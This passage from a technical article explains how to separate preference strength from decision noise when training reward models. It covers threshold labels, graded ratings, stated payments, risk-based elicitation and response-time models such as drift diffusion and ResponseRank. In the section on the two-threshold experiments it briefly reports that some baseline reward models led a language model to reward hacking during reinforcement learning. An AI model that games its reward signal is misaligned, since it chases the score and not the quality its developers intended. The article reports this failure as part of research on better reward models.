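| Pass the threshold at 0 | 84% | 69% |
| Pass the threshold at 1 | 50% | 50% |
| z_1 and z_2 | 1 and 0 | 0.5 and 0 |
| Spread, s | 1 | 2 |
| Mean, r | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of beating a response with mean 0 and spread 1 | 76% | 67% |

A reward model trained only on comparisons with that third response would score A above B. The pass rates show that the two are equally good on average and that B's rewards vary more.

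Unlike Thurstone's method, this one can be used on a single response without comparing it to others, but it needs many ratings. With 100 raters, the estimate of B's mean would have a standard error of about 0.25, but the 95% interval for B's spread would run from about 1.4 to 3.4. Fang and colleagues note that the labels are less informative when the thresholds are very close together, because the two pass rates are nearly the same, or when the thresholds are very extreme, because almost everything passes or fails.

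### Raters who use different thresholds

The thresholds have to be the same on every prompt. Suppose raters are stricter on medical questions, so that the thresholds there are 0 and 2 instead of 0 and 1. A medical answer with a mean of 2 and a spread of 2 would then have pass rates of 84% and 50%. An analyst who assumed thresholds of 0 and 1 would estimate a mean of 1 and a spread of 1, the same as for response A. The analyst couldn't detect the mistake by comparing medical answers, because halving every mean and spread on a prompt leaves its choice rates unchanged. This method replaces the assumption of constant variance with one of constant thresholds, which can also be false.

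Differences between raters cause a milder problem. Some raters may be strict and others lenient, so that their personal thresholds vary around the official ones with a standard deviation of t. The formula then gives √(s² + t²) instead of the true spread, s. The estimated mean is still right, because both thresholds vary by the same amount, but a response with a spread of 1 appears to have a spread of 2 when t is 1.73.

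Rating noise can differ from comparison noise. A strict rater marks both responses down, so strictness doesn't affect which one wins. If two responses have means of 1 and 0 and true spreads of 1, the first wins 76% of comparisons. An analyst who used the inflated spreads of 2 from the ratings would predict 64%. With enough comparisons of the same pair, the difference between the predicted and observed win rates would reveal the problem.

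### Tests of the two-threshold model

Fang and colleagues tested the method on four datasets in which several raters judged each pair. In one of them, PersonalLLM, the raters were ten existing reward models instead of people. Fang and colleagues compared the method with a Gaussian model without thresholds and with two Bradley–Terry models, one trained on the share of votes for each response and the other on the majority verdict. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, a public test of whether reward models score the better response higher. It lists the better of the two Bradley–Terry results and the method's range of results across three sources of threshold labels.

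| Training data | Reward model's parameters | Bradley–Terry | Gaussian, no thresholds | Gaussian with two thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 1 billion | 58.6% | 48.1% | 55.6–67.0% |
| HelpSteer2 | 1 billion | 73.5% | 68.7% | 72.7–74.9% |
| HelpSteer3 | 1 billion | 69.1% | 65.7% | 70.0–71.6% |
| PersonalLLM | 1 billion | 71.3% | 70.6% | 70.3–71.7% |
| MultiPref | 3 billion | 75.9% | 73.2% | 78.4–82.1% |
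| HelpSteer3 | 3 billion | 79.4% | 78.7% | 79.9–83.8% |
| MultiPref | 8 billion | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.7–83.1% |
| HelpSteer2 | 8 billion | 87.1% | 88.2% | 87.6–88.8% |

The best two-threshold model won in every row, but by less than 1.5 percentage points on HelpSteer2 and PersonalLLM. The gains were largest on MultiPref, where some of the smallest models without thresholds did worse than guessing.

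The researchers also used the MultiPref reward models to improve a small language model, and measured quality with a different, larger reward model. Two-threshold models selected better responses in best-of-N sampling. They also gave stable results in reinforcement learning, while the plain Gaussian model and the model trained on majority verdicts soon led to reward hacking. Selection improved further when the score was a low quantile of the reward distribution, r + Φ⁻¹(q)s with q below one half, which penalises responses with a large spread.

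These gains don't establish that the model learned strength and noise correctly, because the threshold labels all came from models rather than people. One set came from Skywork, an existing reward model, and the others from two DeepSeek language models that graded responses on six criteria. The researchers combined the grades into one score and put the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles. Skywork alone scored 93.1% on RewardBench, far above most of the models in the table, so a model trained with its labels may have improved simply by learning Skywork's more accurate judgements, which none of the competing models received. Copying can't explain all of the gains, though, because a 3-billion-parameter model trained with one DeepSeek judge's labels on HelpSteer3 scored 83.8%, compared with 81.7% for the judge alone.

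The labels also don't fit the formula, which requires the share of raters who would pass a response. Each response received only one score, so it always passes or always fails. The apparent spread is therefore variation in scores among responses that the network treats as similar, which may have little to do with how much people disagree about any one of them. If the scores come from a reward model trained on comparisons, they are already in units of noise, so thresholds on them have the original problem too.

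Fang and colleagues simulated labels that follow the assumptions, drawing every threshold label from the same normal distribution that generates the choices. The two-threshold model recovered both means and spreads, and it still beat the plain Gaussian model when up to 40% of the labels were wrong. They also point out that, on the real data, thresholds weakened the strong correlation between estimated means and spreads. But we don't know the true correlation, so we can't tell whether the thresholds improved the estimates.

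### Graded ratings

Ratings on a longer scale can measure preference strength more directly, because noise that is zero on average cancels out when ratings are averaged. Suppose raters give response A an average of 3 and response B an average of 2, with independent normal noise of standard deviation 1 on each rating. If the noise doubles, the averages stay at 3 and 2, but the share of raters who put A above B falls from 76% to 64%. This works only away from the ends of the scale. Nobody can overrate a response that deserves the top mark, so noise lowers its average. The steps also have to be equal, but raters may not see the step from 1 to 2 as the same size as the step from 3 to 4.

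Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, collected ratings and comparisons for the same responses. Annotators first rated each response on five-point scales, then said which of the two was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. The comparisons distinguished responses more finely than the ratings did, since annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings. The two measures were closely correlated (0.90), partly because the same people gave both in one sitting.

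Agreement between annotators was initially moderate, at 0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.88 after the researchers kept only the three most similar judgements for each pair and dropped pairs on which annotators remained divided. This filtering makes the training data cleaner but removes evidence of how noisy the judgements were.

There are several ways to use the answers about how much better a response is. Let d be the reward margin of the chosen response over the rejected one and m the stated strength, from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better". Wang and colleagues compared these losses:

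| Method | Loss for one comparison |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry | −log F(d) |
| Margin Bradley–Terry | −log F(d − m) |
| Scaled Bradley–Terry | −m log F(d) |

Suppose 75% of raters choose A over B, and everyone states the same strength of preference. Ordinary Bradley–Terry fits a gap of 1.10 in A's favour. The margin version fits 1.78 if they all say "slightly better" and 3.70 if they all say "much better". A greater stated strength therefore widens the fitted gap, but the gap still depends on the share of raters who choose A, and therefore on noise.

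The scaled version works differently. If a share p of raters choose A with average strength m_A, and the rest choose B with average strength m_B, the best margin for A is

log[p m_A/((1 − p) m_B)]

When both sides feel equally strongly, the strengths cancel and the margin is the ordinary log odds. When 75% find A slightly better and 25% find B much better, the margin is zero. Under the scaled loss, strong preferences can outweigh a larger number of mild ones, but a unanimous "much better" doesn't produce a larger margin than a unanimous "slightly better". The scaling mainly makes the network fit pairs with large stated differences more closely when it can't fit every pair.

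Scaled Bradley–Terry scored 92.7 on RewardBench, against 91.5 for both the ordinary and the margin versions. A regression model that predicted the helpfulness ratings scored 93.0. Training that regression model further with the scaled loss raised its score to 93.7, and another adjustment raised it to 94.1, the highest of more than 140 reward models in October 2024. Wang and colleagues conclude that ratings and comparisons work about equally well if training uses the strength information. RewardBench checks only which response scores higher, so these results don't show which method measures preference strength best.

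The ranking is now out of date. The Skywork model that Fang and colleagues used has 3 billion parameters and scored 93.1% in their test, close to what Wang and colleagues needed 70 billion parameters to achieve. Later work has also moved towards predicting a whole distribution of ratings. Fang and colleagues describe a 2026 paper by Longze Chen and colleagues, who train a reward model on coarse quality categories such as good, normal and bad, as the closest work to their own.

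### Finding the point of indifference

Economists usually avoid rating scales and measure strength by what people would give up. To find out how much better Mira thinks A is than B, an experimenter can add a sum of money to B and raise it until she chooses each option half the time. If A is worth v dollars more than B and the added sum is x, then

P(A over B plus x) = F((v − x)/σ)

where σ is now in dollars. When the noise is symmetric around zero, this probability is 50% exactly when x = v, whatever σ is. Suppose that one unit of utility is worth a dollar to both Mira and Tom. They make the same choices at first, but money soon separates them:

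| Added to B | Mira chooses A (v = 1, σ = 1) | Tom chooses A (v = 3, σ = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 73% | 73% |
| $1 | 50% | 66% |
| $2 | 27% | 58% |
| $3 | 12% | 50% |

The point where each column crosses 50% gives the strength, and the steepness of the fall gives the noise. At that point, a logit probability falls by 1/(4σ) per dollar. The experiment recovers both quantities only in dollars, so comparing Mira with Tom still requires assuming that a dollar is worth the same to both.

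The method also depends on the noise being symmetric. If someone picks A without considering the options 20% of the time and otherwise follows the formula, the choices split evenly at v + 0.51σ, so the estimate again depends on the noise. Random lapses that favour neither option don't shift the 50:50 point. In a group of people who each choose consistently, that point is the median value, which can be far from the average if a minority cares intensely.

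Mazeika and colleagues used the same method on AI models, offering them a choice between $1,000 now and a larger sum after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they fitted a logistic curve and found the delayed sum that the model would choose half the time. Random answers make this sum harder to estimate, but symmetric noise doesn't shift it.

### Putting a price on text

An analyst can vary the fare of a train ticket and observe how choices change, but a chatbot's answer has no comparable attribute. Length can't serve as one, because making an answer longer doesn't improve it by a fixed amount and some people prefer shorter answers. The experimenter therefore has to pair the answer with something external, such as a payment, a delay or a risk.

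Whitfill and Slocum asked five labellers how much they would pay to replace one response with a better one, for more than 25,000 pairs, with a fixed budget to spread over the prompts. The labellers valued replacing an answer that consisted only of "#NAME?" at 6.34, and replacing an accurate but informal description of the nuclear family at 0.13. They reported that stating an amount took 6 to 10% longer than choosing the better response. A reward model can learn to match the stated amounts by minimising squared error, and with enough amounts, noise that averages zero cancels out.

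Nobody paid, so the amounts are statements about hypothetical purchases. Labellers also use money differently, and Whitfill and Slocum correct for this by dividing each labeller's amounts by their standard deviation. This assumes that preferences are equally strong across labellers, and it makes the corrected amounts depend on noise again. Suppose two labellers have the same true values, with a standard deviation of 1, but add noise with standard deviations of 0.5 and 2. Their stated amounts have standard deviations of 1.12 and 2.24, so the correction makes the noisier labeller's preferences look half as strong as the other's.

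Whitfill and Slocum report that a model trained on the stated amounts predicted new amounts with a mean squared error 56% lower than a model trained on choices. This suggests that the amounts contain information about preference strength that the choices lack. But squared error depends on units, and margins learned from choices need not be in the same unit as money. Unless the margins are first rescaled to fit the amounts, some of the improvement could come from the difference in units.

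They also argue against Bradley–Terry on the grounds that the stated amounts don't follow a logistic distribution. But the model assumes a logistic distribution for the noise on a given pair. Amounts collected over thousands of different pairs also reflect how much the pairs differ, so the distribution of the amounts is weak evidence about the noise.

### Using probabilities, and the problem of risk attitude

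Risk can replace money as the common unit. Suppose a rater has to choose between an answer with a typo and a gamble that gives a dangerous factual error with probability p and a flawless answer otherwise. Set the utility of the flawless answer at 0, the typo at −1 and the error at −L. According to expected utility theory, the rater is indifferent when

−1 = −pL,  so L = 1/p

If the choices split evenly at p = 1%, the error is a hundred times as bad as the typo. Raters would need to know about both flaws in advance, which removes the problem of unnoticed errors. The estimate is still wrong if people don't weigh risks as the theory requires. Someone who treats a 1% chance as if it were 3% would be indifferent at a lower probability, so the estimate would overstate how bad they consider the error.

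Gambles can also test utilities fitted to ordinary comparisons. If those utilities measure preference strength, a gamble with even odds should have a utility halfway between the utilities of its two outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger language models came closer to this pattern. This is better evidence that the fitted distances reflect preference strength than accurate predictions of simple choices would be.

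Noise becomes a problem again when an analyst estimates someone's attitude to risk from choice frequencies instead of looking for the point of indifference. Economists often assume that x dollars have a utility of x^(1−ρ)/(1−ρ), where a larger ρ means more aversion to risk (at ρ = 1 the formula becomes ln x). Take a choice between a certain $5 and a gamble that pays $10 or $2 with equal chance, and suppose the choice follows a logit with σ = 0.1:

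| Risk aversion, ρ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.93 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the certain $5 | under 1% | 26% | 73% | 78% | 73% | 61% | 52% |

More risk-averse people should choose the certain $5 more often, but the model predicts the opposite once ρ is high enough. As ρ grows, all the utilities shrink towards zero while σ stays the same, so noise increasingly determines the choice. A person who takes the $5 in 73% of choices could have a ρ of either 0.93 or 2. Jose Apesteguia and Miguel Ballester drew attention to this defect in 2018 and showed that it affects standard models of choice over time as well as risk.

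One remedy they favour is to make ρ random, so that a person's risk aversion varies from choice to choice and the chance of taking the safe option always rises with the person's typical risk aversion. Nathaniel Wilcox had proposed another remedy in 2011, which makes σ proportional to the difference in utility between the best and worst outcomes on offer. In the example, the noise then shrinks along with the utilities, and the chance of choosing the $5 keeps rising with ρ. Both remedies replace constant noise with an assumption about how noise varies between choices, and the estimate of ρ depends on which assumption the analyst adopts.

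Varying the certain sum would settle this example with far weaker assumptions. Someone with a ρ of 0.93 is indifferent between the gamble and $4.57, while someone with a ρ of 2 is indifferent at $3.33. If the noise is symmetric, each person chooses the gamble half the time at that sum, however noisy their choices are.

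## Adding response times

People tend to decide faster when one option is much better than the other, so response times can provide information about preference strength that the choices alone do not. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, collect evidence for this pattern going back to 1937, when Dashiell found it in choices between favourite colours. In 1967 Moyer and Landauer found it even when people just judged which of two numbers was larger. More recent studies extend it to choices about risk and waiting for money, but they estimate utilities with a logit. They therefore show that people decide faster when Δu/σ is large, which could be because the preference is strong or because the noise is low.

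### The drift-diffusion model

Distinguishing preference strength from decision noise requires a model of how a decision unfolds. Psychologists mostly use the drift-diffusion model, which Roger Ratcliff published in 1978. In this model, a person accumulates evidence about two options until the evidence clearly favours one.

1. The evidence X starts at 0.
2. In each short interval dt, it moves by v dt plus a normal random step with mean zero and variance s² dt. The drift v is the average speed at which evidence builds up for A, and s is the noise in it.
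3. When X reaches a, the person picks A. When it reaches −a, the person picks B. The distance a measures caution.

In applications to preferences, the drift is the utility difference, so v = Δu.

To get the choice probability, let L = 2av/s². The expected value of e^(−2vX/s²) stays the same throughout the process, because the effects of the drift and the noise on it cancel. It begins at 1, and it ends at e^(−L) if the person picks A and at e^L if they pick B. If P is the probability of picking A, then

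P e^(−L) + (1 − P) e^L = 1,  which gives  P/(1 − P) = e^L

The log odds of choosing A are therefore L = 2av/s², and the model makes the same predictions about choices as Bradley–Terry. The noise scale σ equals s²/(2a), so it depends on both caution and the noise in the evidence.

The mean decision time T follows from a similar argument. The random steps average zero, so the evidence at the moment of choice has moved by vT on average. It ends at a with probability P and at −a otherwise, an average of a(2P − 1). Setting the two equal gives

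T = a(2P − 1)/v = (a/v) tanh(av/s²)

Now set s to 1. The log odds give a = L/(2v), and substituting this into the formula for T gives

v = √(L(2P − 1)/(2T))

Suppose a person chooses A 90% of the time, so L is 2.20. If their mean decision time is 1 second, v is 0.94 and a is 1.17. If it is 4 seconds, v is 0.47 and a is 2.34. The slower person has half the drift but twice the caution, so they choose A just as often.

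This could solve the problem of the hurried raters, whose noise doubled while their preferences stayed the same. In the drift-diffusion model, hurrying a person lowers a. If a falls from 1.17 to 0.59, the share choosing A falls from 90% to 75% and the mean time falls from 1 to 0.31 seconds. Putting the new figures into the formula gives a drift of 0.94 again, so the analyst can see that the preference hasn't changed.

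Response times are especially useful when choices are nearly unanimous. With a = 1 and s = 1, a drift of 3 gives A 99.8% of the choices and a drift of 6 gives it practically all of them. A few hundred choices couldn't distinguish the two drifts, but the mean response times differ, at 0.33 and 0.17 seconds. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, applied a simplified version of the model to bandit algorithms, which choose their next question based on earlier answers. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, report that response times made learning substantially more data-efficient and took almost no effort to collect.

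### The missing unit

Multiplying v, a and s by the same positive constant changes neither L nor T. It only rescales X, so the full distribution of response times also stays the same. Response times let the analyst separate drift from caution, but the analyst still has to fix the unit of X and can do so by setting s to 1.

For one person and one pair of options, this is a harmless normalisation. Comparing two people also requires assuming that something is equal between them. Mira and Tom both choose A 73% of the time, but Tom's preference is three times as strong as Mira's. Since σ is s²/(2a), Tom's larger σ could come from less caution, noisier evidence or some combination of noise and caution. The table shows what an analyst would infer from Tom's response times in three cases.

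| How Tom differs from Mira, apart from his drift | His mean time relative to hers | Inferred strength relative to hers, assuming equal s | Inferred strength relative to hers, assuming equal a |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third of the caution, same s | 1/9 | 3 | 9 |
| Same caution, s² three times as large | 1/3 | 1.7 | 3 |
| Caution and s both three times as large | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The correct answer is 3 in every row. Assuming equal s gives 3 in the first row, and assuming equal caution gives 3 in the second, but in the third row Tom's choices and times are identical to Mira's.

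### Preferences without a noise distribution

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues assume much less about the decision process. In their model, the utility difference D fluctuates from one choice to the next around its mean, Δu. Its distribution can have almost any shape, provided it has no gaps, and can vary from pair to pair. The person picks A when D is positive and B when it is negative. Response time depends only on the size of D. Larger differences produce faster choices, but the analyst doesn't need to know the exact relationship.

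Without response times, choices can't even show which option has the higher mean utility in this model, because the noise may be lopsided. In an example from the 2018 paper, a person chooses between a sure payment of 1 and a 5% chance of 20. Their attitude to risk varies from choice to choice, and they take the sure payment 60% of the time. But when they favour the lottery, they tend to favour it by more, so its mean utility is 0.05 higher than that of the sure payment.

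Times can rule out this kind of asymmetry. Suppose that at every time t, people have made at least as many choices of A by then as choices of B. If p is the share choosing A, and F_A(t) and F_B(t) are the shares of A choices and B choices made by time t, the condition is

p F_A(t) ≥ (1 − p) F_B(t)  for every t

The choices made by time t are those in which the size of D exceeded some threshold x. The condition therefore means that D is above x at least as often as it is below −x, for every x. Since

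Δu = ∫₀^∞ [Pr(D > x) − Pr(D < −x)] dx

and the expression in brackets is never negative, Δu can't be negative either. A is at least as good as B, whatever the distribution of the noise.

In the lottery example, the fastest fifth of choices would all be for the lottery, although most choices overall are for the sure payment. The condition fails for both options, so the method supports no conclusion. An analyst using it would avoid wrongly inferring that the sure payment has the higher mean utility, but wouldn't be able to establish that the lottery does.

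This result concerns only the direction of a preference. To compare strengths, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also assume that the noise is symmetric. Suppose the person chooses A with frequency p, where p is above one half. By symmetry, D is above 2Δu as often as it is below zero, which is 1 − p of the time. The choices with D above 2Δu are therefore the fastest fraction (1 − p)/p of all choices of A. The response time at that percentile is the time the person takes when D is exactly 2Δu, so a shorter time means a stronger preference.

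This works even if σ varies between pairs. In the earlier example of two prompts with equally strong preferences, σ was 0.5 on one and 2 on the other, and raters chose the better response 88% and 62% of the time. The right percentiles are the 14th for the first prompt and the 61st for the second. Both correspond to D = 2, so the times at these percentiles would be equal, even though one preference appeared four times as strong from the choice frequencies alone. Comparing median times would be misleading, because the extra noise on the second prompt makes D larger on average and the choices quicker.

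The percentiles rank preferences by strength, but they don't show how much stronger one is than another, because the relationship between D and time is unknown. The method also assumes that this relationship is the same for both pairs. It therefore replaces the constant-variance assumption with one about speed, which can also be false.

Researchers can use choices to test the resulting order. If people choose C over A slowly and C over B quickly, as measured by the right response-time percentiles, then C is only a little better than A and much better than B. They should therefore choose A over B more than half the time, even if nobody has compared the two. If the noise also has the same distribution for every pair, the method predicts the exact choice rate. In the published version of the paper, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues (2021) report that their tools achieved "remarkable prediction accuracy"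 in an application. Percentiles require repeated choices between the same options, so the method doesn't suit preference datasets with one label per pair.

### Averaging over raters who each answer once

One label per pair may be enough to estimate an average over many raters. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, assume that every rater follows the drift-diffusion model with s = 1 and the same caution, a, but a different drift. They want to estimate the average drift without knowing who the raters are.

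They first estimate a from the fastest answers. When the bounds are far apart, very quick decisions are rare whatever the drift, and as λ grows,

−log E[e^(−λT)]/√(2λ)

approaches a, where T is now the time of a single decision. (A large λ gives the shortest times almost all the weight. The researchers also combine estimates at λ and 4λ to reduce the error.)

Each choice then gets a weight that depends on its response time, positive for A and negative for B. For fast choices, the size of the weight at time t is close to a/t − 1/a. When a is 1, the size is 3.0 for a choice after a quarter of a second, 1.0 after half a second and 0.16 after a full second. The expected weight of a rater's choice equals that rater's drift. Averaging the weights over raters therefore gives the average drift, so a minority with strong preferences can outweigh a majority with mild ones.

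In the earlier Pell Grant example, the 20% of users who needed the grant made the same choices whether reading about it was worth 10 units to them or 2. If a is 10 and s is 1, they take 1 second on average in the first case and 5 seconds in the second. The other 80%, who lose 1 unit by reading about it, average 10 seconds in both cases. We could therefore use response times to tell whether mentioning the grant is worthwhile on average.

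Echenique and colleagues tested the method on real decision times from 98 people, who chose between a smaller sum today and a larger one after 1 to 365 days. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each person's choices, averaged the two coefficients over people, and tried to recover the direction of that average from an anonymous sample. With 5,000 choices, the method using response times gave an estimate whose cosine similarity to the average was about 0.998, an angle of about 3.6°. A pooled Bradley–Terry model gave 0.993 to 0.994, or about 6.5°.

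This is encouraging evidence from real people, although the baseline was already close. But the average that Echenique and colleagues tried to recover came from choices alone, so it measured each person's preferences in units of that person's noise. The test therefore shows that response times help to recover an average of Δu/σ. They also write that response times determine the scale of utility, which is true only because they set s to 1 for everyone. They acknowledge that caution may differ between annotators or change over time.

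### Ranking comparisons by speed

Another option is to model response times directly as a function of preference strength. *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* (2025) does this with a Bayesian model that can give times a gamma distribution. *ResponseRank*, by Kaufmann and colleagues, avoids specifying such a function because the function may differ between people and tasks. The method assumes only that, among similar comparisons by the same rater, faster ones tend to reflect stronger preferences.

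Their method groups the comparisons by rater, and if necessary by other factors such as text length, then ranks each group from fastest to slowest. Let d_j be the reward margin of the chosen response over the rejected one in the j-th fastest comparison. The loss for a group of k comparisons is

−Σ_j log[e^(d_j)/(1 + e^(d_j) + e^(d_(j+1)) + … + e^(d_k))]

This is the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to rankings. The 1 in the denominator represents an artificial item with a margin of zero, which always comes last in the ranking. Placing it last pushes every other margin above zero, so that the model agrees with the choices. When a group has only one comparison, the formula becomes the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, so comparisons without times can go into the same training run.

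Suppose a rater makes one choice in 1 second and another in 5 seconds. Margins of 2 for the fast choice and 0.5 for the slow one give a loss of 0.78, and swapping the margins raises it to 1.93. The Bradley–Terry loss is 0.60 in both cases because it does not depend on response time. Because the fitted margins must also fit the order of the response times, they no longer estimate the log odds of a choice.

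To measure success, Kaufmann and colleagues propose the Pearson distance correlation:

Corr(|u(X) − u(X′)|, |û(X) − û(X′)|)

Here X and X′ are two random items, u is the true utility and û is the fitted utility. A value of 1 means that the fitted gaps are proportional to the true ones, up to an added constant, and 0 means no linear relationship. Researchers can compute this measure only in simulations, because it requires the true utilities. Bradley–Terry models fitted to choices alone achieved correlations of about 0.5 on it.

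### Simulated times

Kaufmann and colleagues first tested the method on the simulated items described earlier, with simulated response times. Five artificial raters made the comparisons, and the researchers multiplied the raters' times by random factors to imitate differences in speed. The table shows the average distance correlation over 100 trials.

| Simulated choices and times | Bradley–Terry | ResponseRank | ResponseRank without grouping by rater | ResponseRank with shuffled times |
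|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| Bradley–Terry choices, times drawn separately | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Drift-diffusion model | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.23 |

Shuffling the times removed the benefit, so the improvement came from the times and not from the form of the loss. Grouping by rater was also essential. (The text of the paper describes the ungrouped version as slightly better than Bradley–Terry, but its tables show that it was worse.)

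A method that predicted times from a fixed formula scored only 0.23 to 0.37. When the simulated raters were all equally fast, it scored 0.70 in the noiseless condition, slightly above ResponseRank's 0.66, because it used the same formula that generated the times.

ResponseRank matched Bradley–Terry's performance with 61 to 83% of the training data. This result applies only to the simulations, where response times were informative by design. The gain was smallest with drift diffusion, the most realistic of the three accounts, where accuracy on new pairs rose from 76.3% to 77.7%. It rose from 76.9% to 80.8% when the times were drawn separately.

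### Real annotation times

The researchers then trained reward models with 8 billion parameters on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared chatbot responses. Each pair has four annotations, and the researchers randomly chose one as the training label. They tried several signals for ranking the comparisons, including the time annotators spent on them. The table shows average scores over 30 runs on RewardBench and its successor, RewardBench 2.

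| Signal used for the ranking | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (Bradley–Terry) | 78.4 | 52.6 |
| Random order | 76.3 | 47.7 |
| Response time | 74.0 | 47.2 |
| Stated strength (slight or clear) | 79.2 | 53.2 |
| Agreement among the four annotators | 80.0 | 55.6 |

Ordering comparisons by real response times did no better than ordering them at random, even though Kaufmann and colleagues grouped the comparisons by both annotator and text length. They suggest this may be because the recorded times also included rating helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, stating how strong the preference was and justifying the answers.

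The paper's main language result therefore uses agreement among annotators instead of response time. With this signal, ResponseRank gained 3 points on RewardBench 2 and matched Bradley–Terry with about 30% fewer pairs. But agreement is mostly a choice frequency, with extra weight for clear preferences, so it doesn't separate strength from noise. The comparison also favours ResponseRank because it used a summary of four annotations per pair, while Bradley–Terry used one label.

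In a smaller experiment, the researchers trained reward models for three simulated robots and a driving task. They used the true difference in reward between two attempts at the task as the ranking signal. ResponseRank generally improved the reward models and the resulting behaviour, but with five runs per setting the differences were often within the margin of error. The experiment shows what accurate information about preference strength might achieve, but not whether response times can provide it.

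### What spoils the signal

The most obvious problem is that the formula for v uses decision time, but a clock that starts when the responses appear also counts reading time. Suppose raters choose the better response 90% of the time on two pairs and take 1 second to decide each time, but one pair takes 10 seconds to read and the other takes 40. If the analyst uses the total times, the estimated drifts are 0.28 and 0.15 instead of 0.94 for both, so the preference appears about half as strong for the longer pair as for the shorter one.

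Psychologists handle this by adding a "non-decision time" to the model, and Echenique and colleagues discuss a similar adjustment. It works best when this time is nearly constant, as it may be when people choose between two pictures of snacks. For long texts, reading times can easily vary by more than the decision itself takes, and raters may decide before they finish reading. Errors in the adjustment are particularly damaging to a method that estimates caution from the fastest answers.

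People also differ in how fast they read, think and click. If one rater takes twice as long as another on every question, the formula makes all of that rater's preferences look 29% weaker. Ranking times within each rater removes this error but prevents direct comparison of preference strength between raters. *Who Likes It More?* (2025) proposes using response times to elicit the preferences of groups in surveys. Comparisons between groups could be wrong if, for example, one group is older and answers every question more slowly.

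Inattention can make response times too long or too short. If a rater makes 99 decisions that average 1 second and takes a ten-minute phone call during another, the mean rises to 7 seconds and the estimated drift falls from 0.94 to 0.35. An analyst can limit the damage by using ranks or dropping extreme times. Careless answers are harder to deal with because a rater who clicks without reading answers very quickly, and ResponseRank would treat those clicks as the rater's strongest preferences.

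Even perfectly measured response times may reflect how easily people can tell two responses apart rather than how much they care about the difference. For example, a rater may spot a typo at once but need a minute to find a dangerous error in a medical answer. The drift-diffusion model would then assign the typo a larger drift, and so a stronger preference, although the rater would much rather avoid the medical error.
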